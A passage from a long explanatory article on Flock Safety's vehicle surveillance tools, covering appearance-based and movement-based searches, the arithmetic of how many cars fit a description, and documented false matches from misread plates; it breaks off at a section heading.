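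The reordering matters because an embedding doesn't always preserve which word describes which object. Suppose the F-150 query scores 0.31 against the right truck, 0.29 against a white F-150 with a toolbox, 0.28 against a white van with a ladder on its roof and 0.17 against a red sedan. The sedan is clearly wrong, but the other three scores are too close to rank reliably. The scores also have no natural cutoff, so the software's makers have to decide how many results to show.

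Liu and colleagues' comparison of older search methods on footage of an intersection in Bellevue shows what FreeForm adds to a menu of filters. Software with fixed categories answered in about half a second but could not search for "SUV", which was not one of its categories. Software that went through the footage again for each query could search for "red car in road" but took much longer. LOVO was up to 85 times faster than existing methods because it had already done the slow image processing before the query.

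#### What Flock's version does

Flock has not published FreeForm's design. The best clue is still the job advertisement that linked it to embeddings.

WIRED's reconstruction of Flock's search screen, which TechRadar covered in September 2026, confirms that officers have a free-form query box next to the ordinary filters. TechRadar claims that the box works only with video cameras, but Flock says that this limit applies only to searches for people and that searches for vehicles also cover plate readers. Flock is probably right, since any customer could check its claim within minutes, and TechRadar may have applied the limit on searches for people to all searches.

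If so, Flock probably also computes embeddings of its plate readers' photographs, or runs some other general image model on them. A ladder in a truck bed is not among the ten attributes that Lieberman lists, so software could not find one just by translating the phrase into those filters. A general image model would also explain why Flock Safety's *Flock LPR* claims that FreeForm and Vehicle Signature together recognize "thousands of unique vehicle characteristics", which would be hard to do with a separate classifier for each trait.

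Before using the software, officers accept an on-screen notice that they are responsible for their searches and that Flock records every query. Flock blocks search terms for race, but 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reviewed searches for people and found that some included race. WIRED's reconstruction can show what an officer sees and types but not how Flock's servers choose the results.

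### Alerts on a described vehicle

Besides searching stored reads, police can set alerts for future ones. They have long had alerts for plates on a hot list, and Flock also offers them for vehicle descriptions. According to Flock Safety's *Not All License Plate Readers are Equal* (2026), the system can notify officers the moment a suspect's vehicle passes, even if it has no readable plate. FreeForm can also send alerts.

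A Flock Safety brochure includes samples of alerts an officer might receive. One is a custom hot list hit for a black Ford Focus, marked "Vehicle Fingerprint match", and has no plate number. Most of the other samples include a plate number.

It is unclear how many departments use alerts of this kind. The 2024 dispatch manual describes custom hot lists only as a way to get an alert when a particular plate goes by. Flock Safety's *Enhanced LPR* advertises alerts based on a vehicle's description as part of an upgrade, so departments on a basic plan may not have them.

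These alerts are practical only for unusual vehicles. Oakland's plate readers each make about 6,000 reads a day, so 20 equally busy cameras would make about 120,000. If one passing vehicle in 1,000 were a black Ford Focus, an alert for that description would go off about 120 times a day, and officers would soon ignore it. If the description also included a ladder rack and a large decal, and only one passing vehicle in 100,000 matched, the alert would go off about once a day.

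A hit on a description also deserves less trust than a hit on a plate, because several cars can fit the same description, while the state issues a plate number to only one car. Orange's trainers tell officers that they must confirm every hit and that a hit is not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

WIRED also found an "AI-powered watch list" for finding people in Flock's software. An officer marks part of a city, and cameras there monitor the area until someone who fits a description, such as "person wearing scrubs", appears. According to TechRadar, the feature uses video cameras.

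### Getting from a description to a plate number

Most photographs found through a search by appearance come with a plate number. Lieberman claims that Flock's readers read plates with more than 96 percent accuracy. If that figure refers to whole plates, an officer who searches for blue Corollas with roof racks should get the correct plate number with about 24 of every 25 results.

Officers often use the description only to find the plate number, then search by the number instead. In Orange's training outline, officers find the suspect's vehicle among the search results and expand its card, which shows how many times that plate has passed a Flock camera. They then open the lookup tool and select all cameras to get the car's travel history. Registration records provide the owner's name.

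Switching from a description to a plate number can also widen the search. According to *Search Types*, a guide on Have I Been Flocked, a website that helps people check whether police have searched for them, filter searches cover only cameras the agency can access directly through sharing agreements. If the agency has opted in, the lookup tool can cover a whole state or the country. It shows where a plate has been over the past one, seven, 14 or 30 days, sometimes without the photographs. For a department with few sharing partners, a search for a blue Corolla might cover three counties, while the plate lookup that follows might cover most of the country. The difference would be small for Raleigh's police, who reached 76,000 devices in a single search.

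Private customers can also take the first step. In a case described by SecurityInformed, a homeowner saw an attempted burglary and reported the vehicle's color and build. The security chair of the homeowners' association searched Flock's footage for those traits and found a match within minutes. The system displays plate numbers alongside colors. Private customers can't look up the owner in state records, but they can give the plate number to the police.

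Flock has also worked on a faster way to get from a vehicle to a person. *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool*, a 404 Media report based on internal slides and chats it obtained, describes a product called Nova that would use people-search services, data brokers and breached data to "jump from LPR [license plate reader] to person". Such a tool could also name the owner's spouse and associates.

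#### When the plate is missing or belongs to another car

If no camera captures a car's plate, the officer has no number to enter in the lookup tool. To follow the car, the officer must search by appearance again and decide whether, for example, a gray van with no plate on Fourth Street is the one from the crime scene. An alert can help officers stop the van, since few gray vans have no plate.

A thief may use a stolen plate rather than none, because a car without a plate attracts attention. The camera then reads the plate correctly, but the registration records lead to the wrong person. To detect such swaps, Flock announced Plate Swap Insights alongside FreeForm and planned to release it on March 1, 2025. The tool flags a plate that cameras have recorded on more than one vehicle in the past 30 days.

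Such a tool has to compare the plate with the car's appearance. If a plate is on a white Honda sedan on Monday and a black Ford pickup on Thursday, either someone has moved it or the software has made a mistake. Flock doesn't explain how different the vehicles have to look, so a thief who puts the plate on another white Honda sedan might escape notice. With Flock's new seven-day retention period, the tool would also have only a week of reads to compare, unless the agency keeps its data longer.

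### Searching by movement

#### Convoy search

In a convoy search, the officer enters the plate of a known car, and the software lists other vehicles that often pass cameras shortly before or after it. Government Technology gave the example of car thieves who arrive together in one car and leave in two. Once the owner reports the stolen car's plate, a convoy search may turn up the car the thieves arrived in.

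The results depend on how close together in time two vehicles must pass a camera to count as a match. Flock doesn't publish its setting, but i2 Group's *Convoy Analysis*, a manual for another company's software, gives a default of ten seconds before or after the target, which the user can extend to five minutes. At Oakland's average rate, a camera records about four vehicles a minute, so the ten-second setting would pick up one or two other vehicles each time the target passed, and the five-minute setting about 40. The software then has to look for vehicles that appear repeatedly, and a neighbor who leaves for work at the same time as the target each morning will appear as reliably as an accomplice.

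#### Multi-geo search

An officer can run a multi-geo search without knowing which car to look for. For example, if a town has had three burglaries in a week, the officer enters the time and place of each, and the software finds vehicles that were near more than one of them.

| Burglary | Time searched | Different vehicles recorded nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Elm Street | Monday, 1:00 to 2:00 a.m. | 64 |
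| Mill Road | Wednesday, 2:00 to 3:00 a.m. | 41 |
| Park Avenue | Saturday, 1:30 to 2:30 a.m. | 88 |

The software compares the lists and finds nine plates on both the Elm Street and Mill Road lists. Three of those nine are also on the Park Avenue list, so the officer now has three vehicles to look into instead of nearly 200. One belongs to a newspaper carrier, another belongs to a nurse who works late shifts, and the third is a gray van that nobody can account for.

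A car on all three lists isn't necessarily the burglar's. If the town has 20,000 cars and each is equally likely to be out at those hours, the number expected on all three lists by coincidence is 64 × 41 × 88 ÷ 20,000², or about 0.0006. But most cars are parked at two in the morning, and the ones on the road are often the same ones every night. If only 300 cars make up the night traffic on these roads, the expected number rises to 64 × 41 × 88 ÷ 300², or about 2.6, so the gray van may be on all three lists by coincidence.

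The search also works only while Flock still stores the reads. All three burglaries fall within its new seven-day retention standard, but a burglar who strikes once a fortnight would usually escape the search because the reads from one burglary would be deleted before the next. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* describes an exception called Evidence Mode, which preserves the data when an officer ties a search to a case number. Police who searched the area promptly after each burglary could therefore still compare the results weeks later.

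Flock's rivals sell similar tools. Motorola Solutions, for example, advertises convoy analysis and a search for a vehicle seen at the scenes of a series of burglaries.

#### How this differs from searching by appearance

One photograph is enough to show that a car is blue and has a roof rack, so a search by appearance can check each photograph separately. Searching by movement requires at least two reads and a way to tell that they show the same car, usually the plate. The officer in the burglary example never types a plate number, but the software still uses plates to compare the lists. If the gray van had no plate, the software would have to recognize it by its appearance, and Flock doesn't explain whether multi-geo search can do that.

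The two searches also start from different evidence. To search by appearance, police need a witness's description or a video of the car. To search by movement, they may need only a time and a place, and every driver who passed becomes a candidate. An ordinary gray sedan is hard to find by appearance because there are so many, but its owner's routine may stand out, and removing a bumper sticker doesn't hide that routine.

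Reverse searches look for an unknown suspect by starting from a place, a time or a description, and whether they require a warrant is disputed. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, objects to Flock's movement tools because police can use them "to generate suspicion itself" rather than follow up on an existing suspicion. Stanley also asks whether anyone knows of a movement pattern typical of criminals that doesn't also match far larger numbers of innocent people.

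This objection is strong against a search that begins with only a pattern, but weaker against the burglary example, where police are investigating three real crimes. Stanley's main target is Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when "suspect vehicles" have been detected in several states. Flock's wording is unclear about whether police have already marked those vehicles as suspect or the software picks them out because they cross state lines. Stanley's criticism applies fully only if the software picks them out.

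### OS Investigate

In August 2026, WIRED reported on a Flock tool, first called Nightshift and now OS Investigate, that takes searching by movement much further. According to *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026), WIRED's Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron worked with an independent researcher who uses the name Buchodi to reconstruct the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. They built a mock-up of the interface without getting into the tool itself. In the code, they could see the prompts, search forms and intended workflows, but not the AI model's underlying instructions or any checks that run on Flock's servers.

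The tool comes with 69 prewritten prompts, which officers can edit before submitting, according to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. Constantin reports that 19 of the prompts WIRED examined focus on patterns and that 14 need no plate, name or physical description. The officer supplies a place, a period and a behavior, and the tool returns matching vehicles or people. The other 55 prompts presumably start with something more conventional, such as a plate or a name.

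One prompt looks for likely witnesses by going back through two weeks of records and listing the cars that turn up most often in a neighborhood at a certain time of day. A second picks out any car that went to at least three stores within a three-day period, which could match a shoplifting crew or a family doing its holiday shopping. A third is for finding people arrested more than twice in two years, mapping their homes and generating a detailed "workup" on three of them.

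The tool also drops buses, semi-trucks, trailers and business-owned vans from its results, according to Gizmodo. A bus passes the same cameras all day and would otherwise top any list of frequent visitors. With these vehicles removed, the results are mostly people's own cars.

After finding a plate, the tool can link it to names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts. It can draw on police case files, arrest records, 911 dispatch logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. One tool could therefore lead from a pattern on a map to a named person and their relatives.

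The tool's sample prompts are about where and when vehicles appear, although some headlines mention "how they drive" or "driving habits", which could suggest that it analyzes speed or braking. Flock told New Mexico legislators in *Shaping a safer New Mexico, together* (2025) that its plate readers do not track speed.

Flock says it is testing OS Investigate with a small group of police agencies and that the features may change before general release. It describes the tool as separate from its plate readers and designed to help investigators use information their agencies can already access. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* notes that Flock did not dispute the features WIRED described. Flock's reply accurately describes its product line but doesn't answer the main concern. A prompt that ranks vehicles by how often they appear in a neighborhood needs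 records of where vehicles have been, and Flock's camera network supplies them.

The police officers WIRED consulted disagreed about the tool. Noel Pichardo, a former officer who reviewed the software and its prompts, said it "sounds completely insane". An anonymous serving officer felt "slightly uncomfortable" about the search for witnesses but thought police should use every tool they have. Buchodi thought the tool might be quite useful to investigators but could flag a lot of innocent activity.

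Chad Marlow, an ACLU attorney, is most concerned that the wording of a prompt can steer the result. An officer who asks the AI to find criminal patterns may get a different answer from one who asks whether there are any. The tool asks for a reason for each search, but WIRED found no sign that the reason must be a certain length or include specific details. Flock's servers may impose limits that the exposed code didn't show, and the agencies testing the tool are best placed to find out.

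## Identifier or description: how many cars fit

A plate number is an identifier that a state assigns to only one vehicle and links to an owner in a registry. A vehicle signature is a description that software derives from the car's appearance, so other cars may share it, and it changes whenever the car's appearance does. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of research on street images, makes the same distinction and calls looking for a suspicious vehicle by color or size alone "rudimentary."

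| | Plate number | Vehicle signature |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | One vehicle per number in each state | May fit one car or hundreds of thousands |
| Persistence | Usually years | Make and body type last as long as the car; a sticker may last a day |
| Link to an owner | State registration records | None, though a decal may name a business |
| Ease of change | Minutes with a screwdriver, but illegal | Seconds for a sticker, days for a paint job, practically impossible for the make |

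A license plate is a weak identifier because it can be removed. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) points out that swapping a plate to avoid enforcement is relatively easy, while changing a car's color is harder and changing its make or model is harder still. A car also has a more permanent identifier, the 17-character vehicle identification number stamped on it by the manufacturer, but roadside cameras can't read that.

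The traits in a car's signature that narrow a search most, such as stickers and racks, are also the easiest to remove, and thousands of cars share the traits that are hardest to change.

### Counting the cars that fit

If the traits in a description are independent, meaning that having one makes a car neither more nor less likely to have another, the expected number of matches is

*N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × …

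where *N* is the number of vehicles and each *p* is the share of vehicles with one of the traits. The table applies this to North Carolina's roughly 6.7 million registered passenger vehicles. The shares are illustrative.

| Trait added | Illustrative share | Vehicles that still fit | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,700,000 | |
| Red | 5% | 335,000 | 4.32 |
| Hatchback | 8% | 26,800 | 3.64 |
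| Roof rack | 3% | 804 | 5.06 |
| A particular sticker | 2% | 16 | 5.64 |

Four ordinary traits narrow 6.7 million vehicles to about 16, few enough for a detective to check each one. The last step assumes that police can search for a particular sticker. If they can filter only by whether a car has a bumper sticker, and one car in five does, about 160 vehicles remain.

The car search site iSeeCars analyzed the colors of more than 22 million used cars sold between January 2025 and May 2026. Red accounted for 7.0 percent of cars from the 2025 model year and 20.1 percent of those from 1996. North Carolina's roads have cars of all ages, so red's share there is probably somewhat above 7 percent. At 7 percent, the full description fits about 23 vehicles instead of 16, and at 10 percent it fits about 32.

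Racks and stickers are harder to count because owners don't register them. Flock could estimate from its own reads what share of cars have them, and it would help an officer to know that a filter for roof racks removes, say, 97 percent of cars.

Many witnesses remember far fewer than four traits. *NTD's Nearly Two-Thirds of Americans Prefer SUVs Over Cars, Trucks (2026)* cites the data company Experian's count of about 117 million SUVs on American roads. Vasilash (2026), in *Vehicles Keep Rolling Along*, also uses Experian data and puts the total number of light vehicles at about 298 million, so about 39 percent are SUVs. About a quarter of new SUVs are white. If North Carolina resembles the country, "white SUV" fits roughly 660,000 of its vehicles.

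#### Traits that go together

Multiplying the shares of two traits gives the wrong count when the traits are correlated, as color and body type are. Full-size pickups make up 16.6 percent of American vehicles, according to Vasilash, which would be about 1.1 million in North Carolina. White vehicles are 25.7 percent of all 2025 vehicles, so multiplying gives 286,000 white pickups. But the white share among trucks is 33.6 percent, which gives about 374,000, almost 90,000 more.

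The error is far larger for yellow sports cars. Yellow cars make up 0.1 percent of cars overall but 2.3 percent of sports cars, so multiplying the overall shares of yellow cars and sports cars undercounts yellow sports cars about twentyfold.

Work vehicles have several such correlated features. A toolbox, a ladder rack and a company decal are each uncommon among vehicles overall, but a contractor's white pickup may well have all three.

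### How much information it takes

The same arithmetic can be done in bits, the unit of information. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so narrowing 6.7 million vehicles to one takes log₂(6,700,000), or about 22.7 bits. A trait with share *p* supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rarer traits supply more. The four traits in the table supply 18.66 bits together, which is about four bits too few and leaves about 16 cars instead of one.

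Bits add up this neatly only for independent traits. In general, two traits A and B supply

log₂(1/*p*(A)) + log₂(1/*p*(B given A))

where the last term uses B's share among the vehicles that already have A. Suppose 3 percent of vehicles have a toolbox and all of those are pickups. "Toolbox" supplies 5.1 bits, and "pickup" by itself would supply 2.6 if one vehicle in six were a pickup. Together they still supply only 5.1, because anyone who knows about the toolbox already knows that the vehicle is a pickup. An odd combination, such as a toolbox on a sedan, can supply more than the sum, but on average correlated traits supply less.

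Color has also become less informative. iSeeCars found that white, black, gray and silver cars rose from 47.3 percent of the 1996 model year to 80.4 percent of the 2025 model year. Based on iSeeCars's color shares, knowing a car's color provides an average of about 3.0 bits of information for the 1996 model year and about 2.6 for 2025.

#### Why one expected match is not enough

A description that supplies exactly 22.7 bits matches one car in North Carolina on average, but there may be two matching cars or none. A California robbery case shows how easily people mistake one expected match for a unique match.

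In 1964, witnesses in Los Angeles described a robber and a getaway driver as an interracial couple in a yellow car. At the trial, the prosecutor had a mathematics instructor explain the multiplication rule for probabilities, then supplied his own estimates of how common six traits were, including one in ten for a partly yellow car. The product was one in 12 million. The Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968). The prosecutor had offered no evidence for his estimates and no proof that the traits were independent. For example, he had counted beards and mustaches separately, though many men with one also have the other.

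The court then assumed for the sake of argument that one in 12 million was right. In an appendix, it worked out how often a population with at least one such couple would have a second:

(chance of two or more) ÷ (chance of one or more)

For a population approaching 12 million couples, the answer is about 41 percent. Applied to cars, the court's method somewhat favors the police, because a witness has already seen one car that fits and the question is whether any other car does too. If the description fits one car in 6.7 million, the chance of at least one more in North Carolina is about 63 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes a description with about 29.3 bits of information.

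A plate with three letters and four digits has about 176 million possible combinations, or 27.4 bits, which is less than 29.3 bits. No two vehicles in North Carolina share a number because the state checks its registry before issuing a plate. If it assigned combinations at random without checking, almost 4 percent of its vehicles would share a number with another one. A description can be made to fit fewer cars, but nobody checks that it fits only one.

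The court also raised the possibility that the witnesses were wrong, which multiplying probabilities can't correct. If the getaway car was orange but witnesses reported a rare shade of yellow, the rarity of that shade would make the police more confident about the wrong car.

### What place and time add

Police rarely search a whole state using only a car's description. They usually know roughly where and when the car was, which narrows the search more than the car's appearance does.

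Suppose 400 cars pass a camera in an hour, which is reasonable for a busy camera because Oakland's average about 250 an hour around the clock. With the illustrative shares, one car in 250 is a red hatchback, so the description fits about 1.6 of the 400. Knowing the camera and the hour narrows 6.7 million cars to 400, which is 14 bits of information, while "red hatchback" adds only eight.

| Reads searched | Number of reads | Expected results for "red hatchback" |
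|---|---|---|
| One camera, one hour | 400 | 1.6 |
| Four cameras, three hours | 4,800 | 19 |
| All reads from the North Carolina pilot | 150 million | 600,000 |

The last row assumes the agencies still have every read from the pilot, but the state's 90-day limit keeps the real number lower. The 600,000 results would also be photographs of only about 27,000 red hatchbacks, each appearing about 22 times.

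The middle row is probably closest to ordinary police work. A witness who says "around five o'clock" may mean any time between four and six, and the driver may have left by any of several roads. Each extra camera or hour adds more red hatchbacks to the search results, but at most one is the car the police want.

SlashGear's claim that the plate "almost becomes optional" is therefore about right for a search of one camera over one hour, but badly wrong for a statewide search. Even in the narrow search, an officer will usually find a red hatchback if the one from the crime took another road, because with an average of 1.6 passing per hour, at least one passes in about 80 percent of hours.

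#### Choosing among the last few cars

Once a search is down to a handful of cars, someone has to compare the photographs, which is difficult when they show different sides of the car. Mots'oehli and Babeli (2026), in *Front-to-Back*, tested this kind of comparison with footage from a car in South Africa that had one camera facing forward and one facing back. Each of their 500 test questions showed a vehicle ahead of the camera car and asked which of at least three candidates in a later rear view was the same vehicle. Police face a similar problem when a doorbell camera shows the front of a car and a plate reader shows the back.

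The researchers gave seven general AI models a close crop of the vehicle. The best of them, GPT-5.5, chose correctly 76.6 percent of the time. SigLIP2 scored 74.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. SigLIP2 turns images into embeddings and belongs to one of the model families named in Flock's job advertisement. Random guessing would have scored 17.8 percent, and software that compared only colors scored 47.6 percent. The 25 human participants averaged 92.2 percent.

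None of these models were trained specifically to match vehicles, so a system built for the task should do better. But as in the VeRi-776 test, the right vehicle was always among the candidates. With only a few candidates, color alone was enough to pick the right car almost half the time, though it would be nearly useless for picking one car out of a state.

### How few sightings single out a car

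Place and time identify a car even better when someone knows about more than one sighting. Gao, Sun and Cai (2019), in *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces*, measured this with plate reader data from Guangzhou, China. The data contained 260 million reads of 14 million vehicles at 516 camera sites in March 2017, with a random code in place of each plate number.

The researchers picked a few reads of one vehicle at random and counted how many vehicles had passed the same cameras in the same time windows. With one read, the count includes every vehicle that passed that camera in that window. With several, it includes only the vehicles that match every read, so it shrinks quickly. Five reads were enough to single out about 90 percent of vehicles, even when the researchers knew only which half of the day each read came from.

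That figure comes from a random sample of 100,000 vehicles, since comparing all 14 million would have taken too much computing. In a separate test with one read per vehicle, the number of matching vehicles grew in proportion to the size of the data set. Five half-day reads would therefore probably single out well under 90 percent of all 14 million vehicles. More exact times would raise that share, and plate readers record the time to the second.

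The reads also have to be spread out. Gao and colleagues give an example of three cars that pass one camera at the same moment. Two of them then pass the next two cameras together, so those extra reads don't help tell them apart, but a read from before their routes met does. In the Guangzhou data, consecutive reads were also much less identifying than scattered ones.

Deleting reads sooner may help less than drivers expect. For vehicles with more than 1,000 reads a month, two weeks of data gave almost the same results as four, because people drive much the same routes every week. Flock's cut in retention from 30 days to seven leaves fewer reads to search, but a few reads from one week could be as distinctive as a few from a month.

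*How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2025) reports an even stronger effect in the phone locations of 100,000 people around Nagoya, Japan, over 75 days. One known place and time singled out about 13 percent of them, and two singled out about 97 percent. The combination of home and workplace was unique for about 68 percent, and adding one more regular stop raised this to about 91 percent. The Guangzhou figures are a better guide to plate readers, because phones also record locations far from any road camera. But the home and work result applies fairly directly to a driver who passes one camera near home and another near the office.

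Such patterns fall between an identifier and a description. They can be unique and last as long as a person's routine, but nobody assigns them or lists them in a registry. Privacy researchers use the term "quasi-identifier" for information that doesn't identify someone by itself but can when combined with other information. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019) points out that any part of a movement record can become a quasi-identifier, depending on what the person searching already knows.

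Both studies used data in which a code already linked each person's or vehicle's records. Flock's network usually links a car's records by plate number. If software had to match cars by appearance instead, a mistake at any camera would mix two cars' movements. A description is therefore much better for finding one read of a car than for assembling its history.

### Hard cases

#### Two identical vans

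If a plumbing company has 40 white vans of the same model, with the same racks and the same large decal, the decal rules out almost every other vehicle in the state but can't narrow the search below 40. The make, color and rack don't narrow it any further. The survey *Vision Technologies with Applications in Traffic Surveillance Systems* (2024) reports that software matches vehicles more accurately when it can see distinctive parts such as roof racks and stickers. Those parts can't distinguish these vans from one another because they are the same on all 40.

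Travel times can help tell similar vehicles apart. If a van passes one camera at 2:00 and an identical-looking one passes a camera 30 miles away at 2:05, they are two different vans. *Object Re-identification via Spatial-temporal Fusion Networks and Causal Identity Matching* (Kim, Moon and Cho, 2024) describes software that learns how long vehicles usually take to get from each camera to the next. A small neural network then combines those times with how alike two pictures look.

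The combined system ranked the right vehicle first for 99.7 percent of queries on VeRi-776, which has 200 test vehicles, and for 89.2 percent on the researchers' own collection of 2,038 vehicles at three intersections. Travel times also can't separate two vans that leave the depot a minute apart. A fleet number painted on the back door could, because the company assigns each number to one van and keeps a list. The number would be a true identifier, even though Flock's filters might treat it as just another decal.

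#### A repainted car with its old plate

If a white car's owner has it painted blue, a plate search still returns every read from before and after the paint job. A search for a white car misses the new reads, and a search for a blue one misses the old ones.

A repainted car's registration may still list the old color, which can look suspicious. The Indiana Lawyer's *Car's color alone doesn't support traffic stop* describes a deputy who pulled over a blue Nissan because its Utah registration listed it as white. Neither Utah nor Indiana required the owner to report a new color, and a federal appeals court agreed that the evidence from the stop was inadmissible. According to Lexipol's *United States v. Brown*, another federal appeals court in 2023 upheld a stop after a similar mismatch because the officer also knew of stolen cars nearby with plates from other vehicles. A photograph can't always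 show whether a mismatch means that the car has changed or that its plate came from another vehicle.

#### A stolen plate on a lookalike

If a thief takes the plate from one gray Toyota Camry and puts it on another, the registry leads to the wrong person, as with any stolen plate, but the signature also seems to confirm the mistake. An officer may feel surer with each match in make, body type and color, but these matches aren't new evidence, because the thief chose the plate to produce them.

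The plate's history now mixes two cars. Police could notice the mix-up if cameras in distant towns recorded the plate a few minutes apart, or if only one car had a dent. Otherwise, they would have to stop one of the cars and check its vehicle identification number.

#### A car with no plate

Removing a car's plate removes an identifier, but the missing plate is itself a searchable trait. If one passing car in 500 has no visible plate, "no plate" provides about nine bits of information, more than "red hatchback", and would match on average 0.8 of the 400 cars in the busy hour.

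A missing plate is still only a description. North Carolina issues only rear plates, so almost all local cars would appear to have no plate if a camera photographed them from the front. Removing the plate makes a car easier to spot on the day but harder to trace afterwards, because police have no number to look up and the car no longer fits the description once the driver puts the plate back.

### Testing the advice to drive a common car

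Carter ended the Jalopnik article by recommending "a boring, common car with no identifiable markings" and added that most Camry drivers should be fine. This is good advice against a search by appearance. The Camry accounts for 2.3 percent of American vehicles, according to Vasilash, so North Carolina would have about 154,000. If 28 percent of them are gray, the figure for new passenger cars, the description "gray Camry" fits about 44,000 cars in the state. It fits two or three cars in the hour when 400 pass the camera.

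A Ford F-150 would be even harder to single out by description, since the model makes up 3.7 percent of all vehicles, or about 248,000 in North Carolina. White is the most common truck color, so a plain white F-150 would match many others. A toolbox, ladder rack or company decal would make it easier to identify, and many people buy pickups to carry such things. Orange paint would make either vehicle stand out, since only 0.3 percent of 2025 vehicles are orange.

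Driving a common car doesn't help when the camera reads the plate, which it normally does. An officer with the plate number can find a gray Camry as quickly as a yellow Lamborghini. A common car also doesn't hide a distinctive commute from a search based on movement. A person who wants to avoid notice on one trip gains more from passing fewer cameras than from choosing a duller color.

Driving a common car also has a drawback that Carter doesn't mention. Its owner is harder to find, but appears more often in police searches for someone else. Whenever an officer searches that busy hour for a gray Camry, the results include the two or three innocent drivers who passed in one, but not the owner of an orange Jeep covered in stickers.

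## False matches: how the wrong car or driver is singled out

A false match is a search result that wrongly identifies a vehicle as the wanted one. When a gray Camry turns up in a search for someone else's car, its owner usually has no trouble because the officer looks at the photograph and moves on, but sometimes the officer believes the match. Some false matches happen because the software misreads a plate or a trait. In others, the software describes the car correctly, but the car only resembles the wanted one. Police can also find the right car and still accuse the wrong person if they treat the car's presence near a crime as proof that its driver committed it.

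### Misread plates

In February 2026 a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread one digit of an SUV's plate. Officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back seat, and took several minutes to realize the mistake. The case appears in the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), which collects plate reader errors since 2018 from news reports and court records. The Institute represents residents who are suing San Jose and Norfolk, Virginia, over their plate readers, so it has a reason to look hard for failures.

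Dirt, plate holders and similar-looking characters cause some misreads. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and officers set a dog on the driver and jailed him for several hours. In Española, New Mexico, a camera read a 2 as a 7, and police handcuffed a 12-year-old whose older sister was driving, according to a lawsuit described by CBS News.

The Institute analyzed 27 cases and blamed machines for about a third of them. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers had already drawn their guns when they discovered the mistake. The list below the analysis has since grown to 37 entries, which fall roughly into the following groups based on their short descriptions.

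| What went wrong | Entries |
|---|---|
| Misread plate | 12 |
| Wrong or outdated hot list entry or other record | 11 |
| Search by appearance that found a lookalike | 1 |
| Right car, wrong conclusion about the driver | 1 |
| Cause unclear from the description | 12 |

Only one case definitely involved a search by appearance, but the number could be as high as 13, because several of the unclear entries record only that police or a camera mistook one car for another. In Lexington, Kentucky, for example, officers went to a couple's home with guns drawn after a Flock camera "misidentified their truck" as one from a road rage incident. That could mean the camera misread a plate or matched a similar truck.

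None of the entries lists a software error about color or body type as the cause. The closest is a 2023 case in Sedgwick County, Kansas, counted above as a misread, in which a Flock camera failed to tell a temporary plate from a permanent one and deputies held a couple at gunpoint. Wrong colors may still be common. A search for blue cars will miss a blue car that the software labeled gray, and nobody will know. If the software labels a gray car blue, the officer can usually see the mistake in the photograph.

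The four longest jail stays on the list run from 12 days to about a month, and none of these entries mentions a misread plate. This may be because an officer can easily check for a misread at the roadside by comparing the car's plate with the one in the alert. A lookalike car has no such obvious sign that it's the wrong one.

### How accurate software can produce mostly false alerts

Lieberman gives Flock's accuracy as over 96 percent for plate characters and over 97 percent for the plate's state. If the two kinds of error are independent, the software gets both right about 93 percent of the time (0.96 × 0.97). The Institute also attributes a 93 percent figure to Flock, though the company may have calculated it differently. Flock has claimed accuracy from 93 to 99 percent at various times, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town*.

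With 20 billion reads a month, a 4 percent error rate would produce 800 million misreads. Almost none of them would match anything on a hot list. Raleigh's cameras set off about one alert for every 12,000 to 13,000 reads, so at that error rate they would make roughly 500 misreads per alert.

Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 Flock alerts from 2023 and 2024 and traced 71 percent of them to incorrect reads, according to records that Business Insider obtained and Carscoops (2026) summarized. One innocent driver kept setting off alerts because the software read a 9 as an 8. The 71 percent is a share of alerts, not all the plates the cameras read, so Jalopnik's headline was wrong to say that the cameras get only 29 percent of plates right.

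Suppose a city's cameras make a million reads and get 4 percent of the plates wrong, producing 40,000 wrong plate numbers. If one in 2,000 of those is on the hot list, the city gets 20 false alerts. If ten of the million reads are of cars that police want, it also gets nine or ten correct alerts. About two-thirds of the alerts are then false, even though the software read 96 percent of the plates correctly.

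Roseville's 71 percent and Flock's 96 percent can therefore both be true. An officer deciding whether to draw a gun needs to know how often an alert is wrong, but Lieberman doesn't give that figure.

The Institute found only one jurisdiction that regularly reports false matches, the Chicago suburb of Oak Park. In a typical reporting period there, police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops prompted by Flock alerts. Oak Park ended its contract in August 2025. In Los Angeles, an audit found that police had improperly investigated 161 people in two months after plate readers flagged their cars, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. The department then let its Flock contract expire.

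### Accuracy figures for traits

The closest thing to an accuracy figure for vehicle traits is secondhand. APH Networks' *Flock’s AI Cameras May Have Misread Over 70% of License Plates* quotes the technology site CNET, which reports that Flock cites independent evaluations in which its cameras correctly classified 92 percent of vehicles by type. The same evaluations found 96 percent accuracy in counting vehicles, so they probably tested the cameras as traffic counters, with broad types such as car, truck and bus. The 92 percent figure doesn't cover color, make or roof racks.

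IPVM, which tests security equipment, could provide an independent check, but it says Flock has repeatedly blocked it from buying Flock products, even at full price. Its recent rankings of plate readers cover Motorola, Axis, Genetec, Rekor, Verkada and others, but not Flock. A Flock spokesperson objected that IPVM tests cameras in an indoor lab, where they aren't meant to work. IPVM says this is false and that Flock has retracted it. Gadget Review's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* reports that a 2021 IPVM test found the wrong state in about 10 percent of reads. The software has probably improved since then, but only an outside test could confirm Flock's current figure.

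### The wrong red Alfa Romeo

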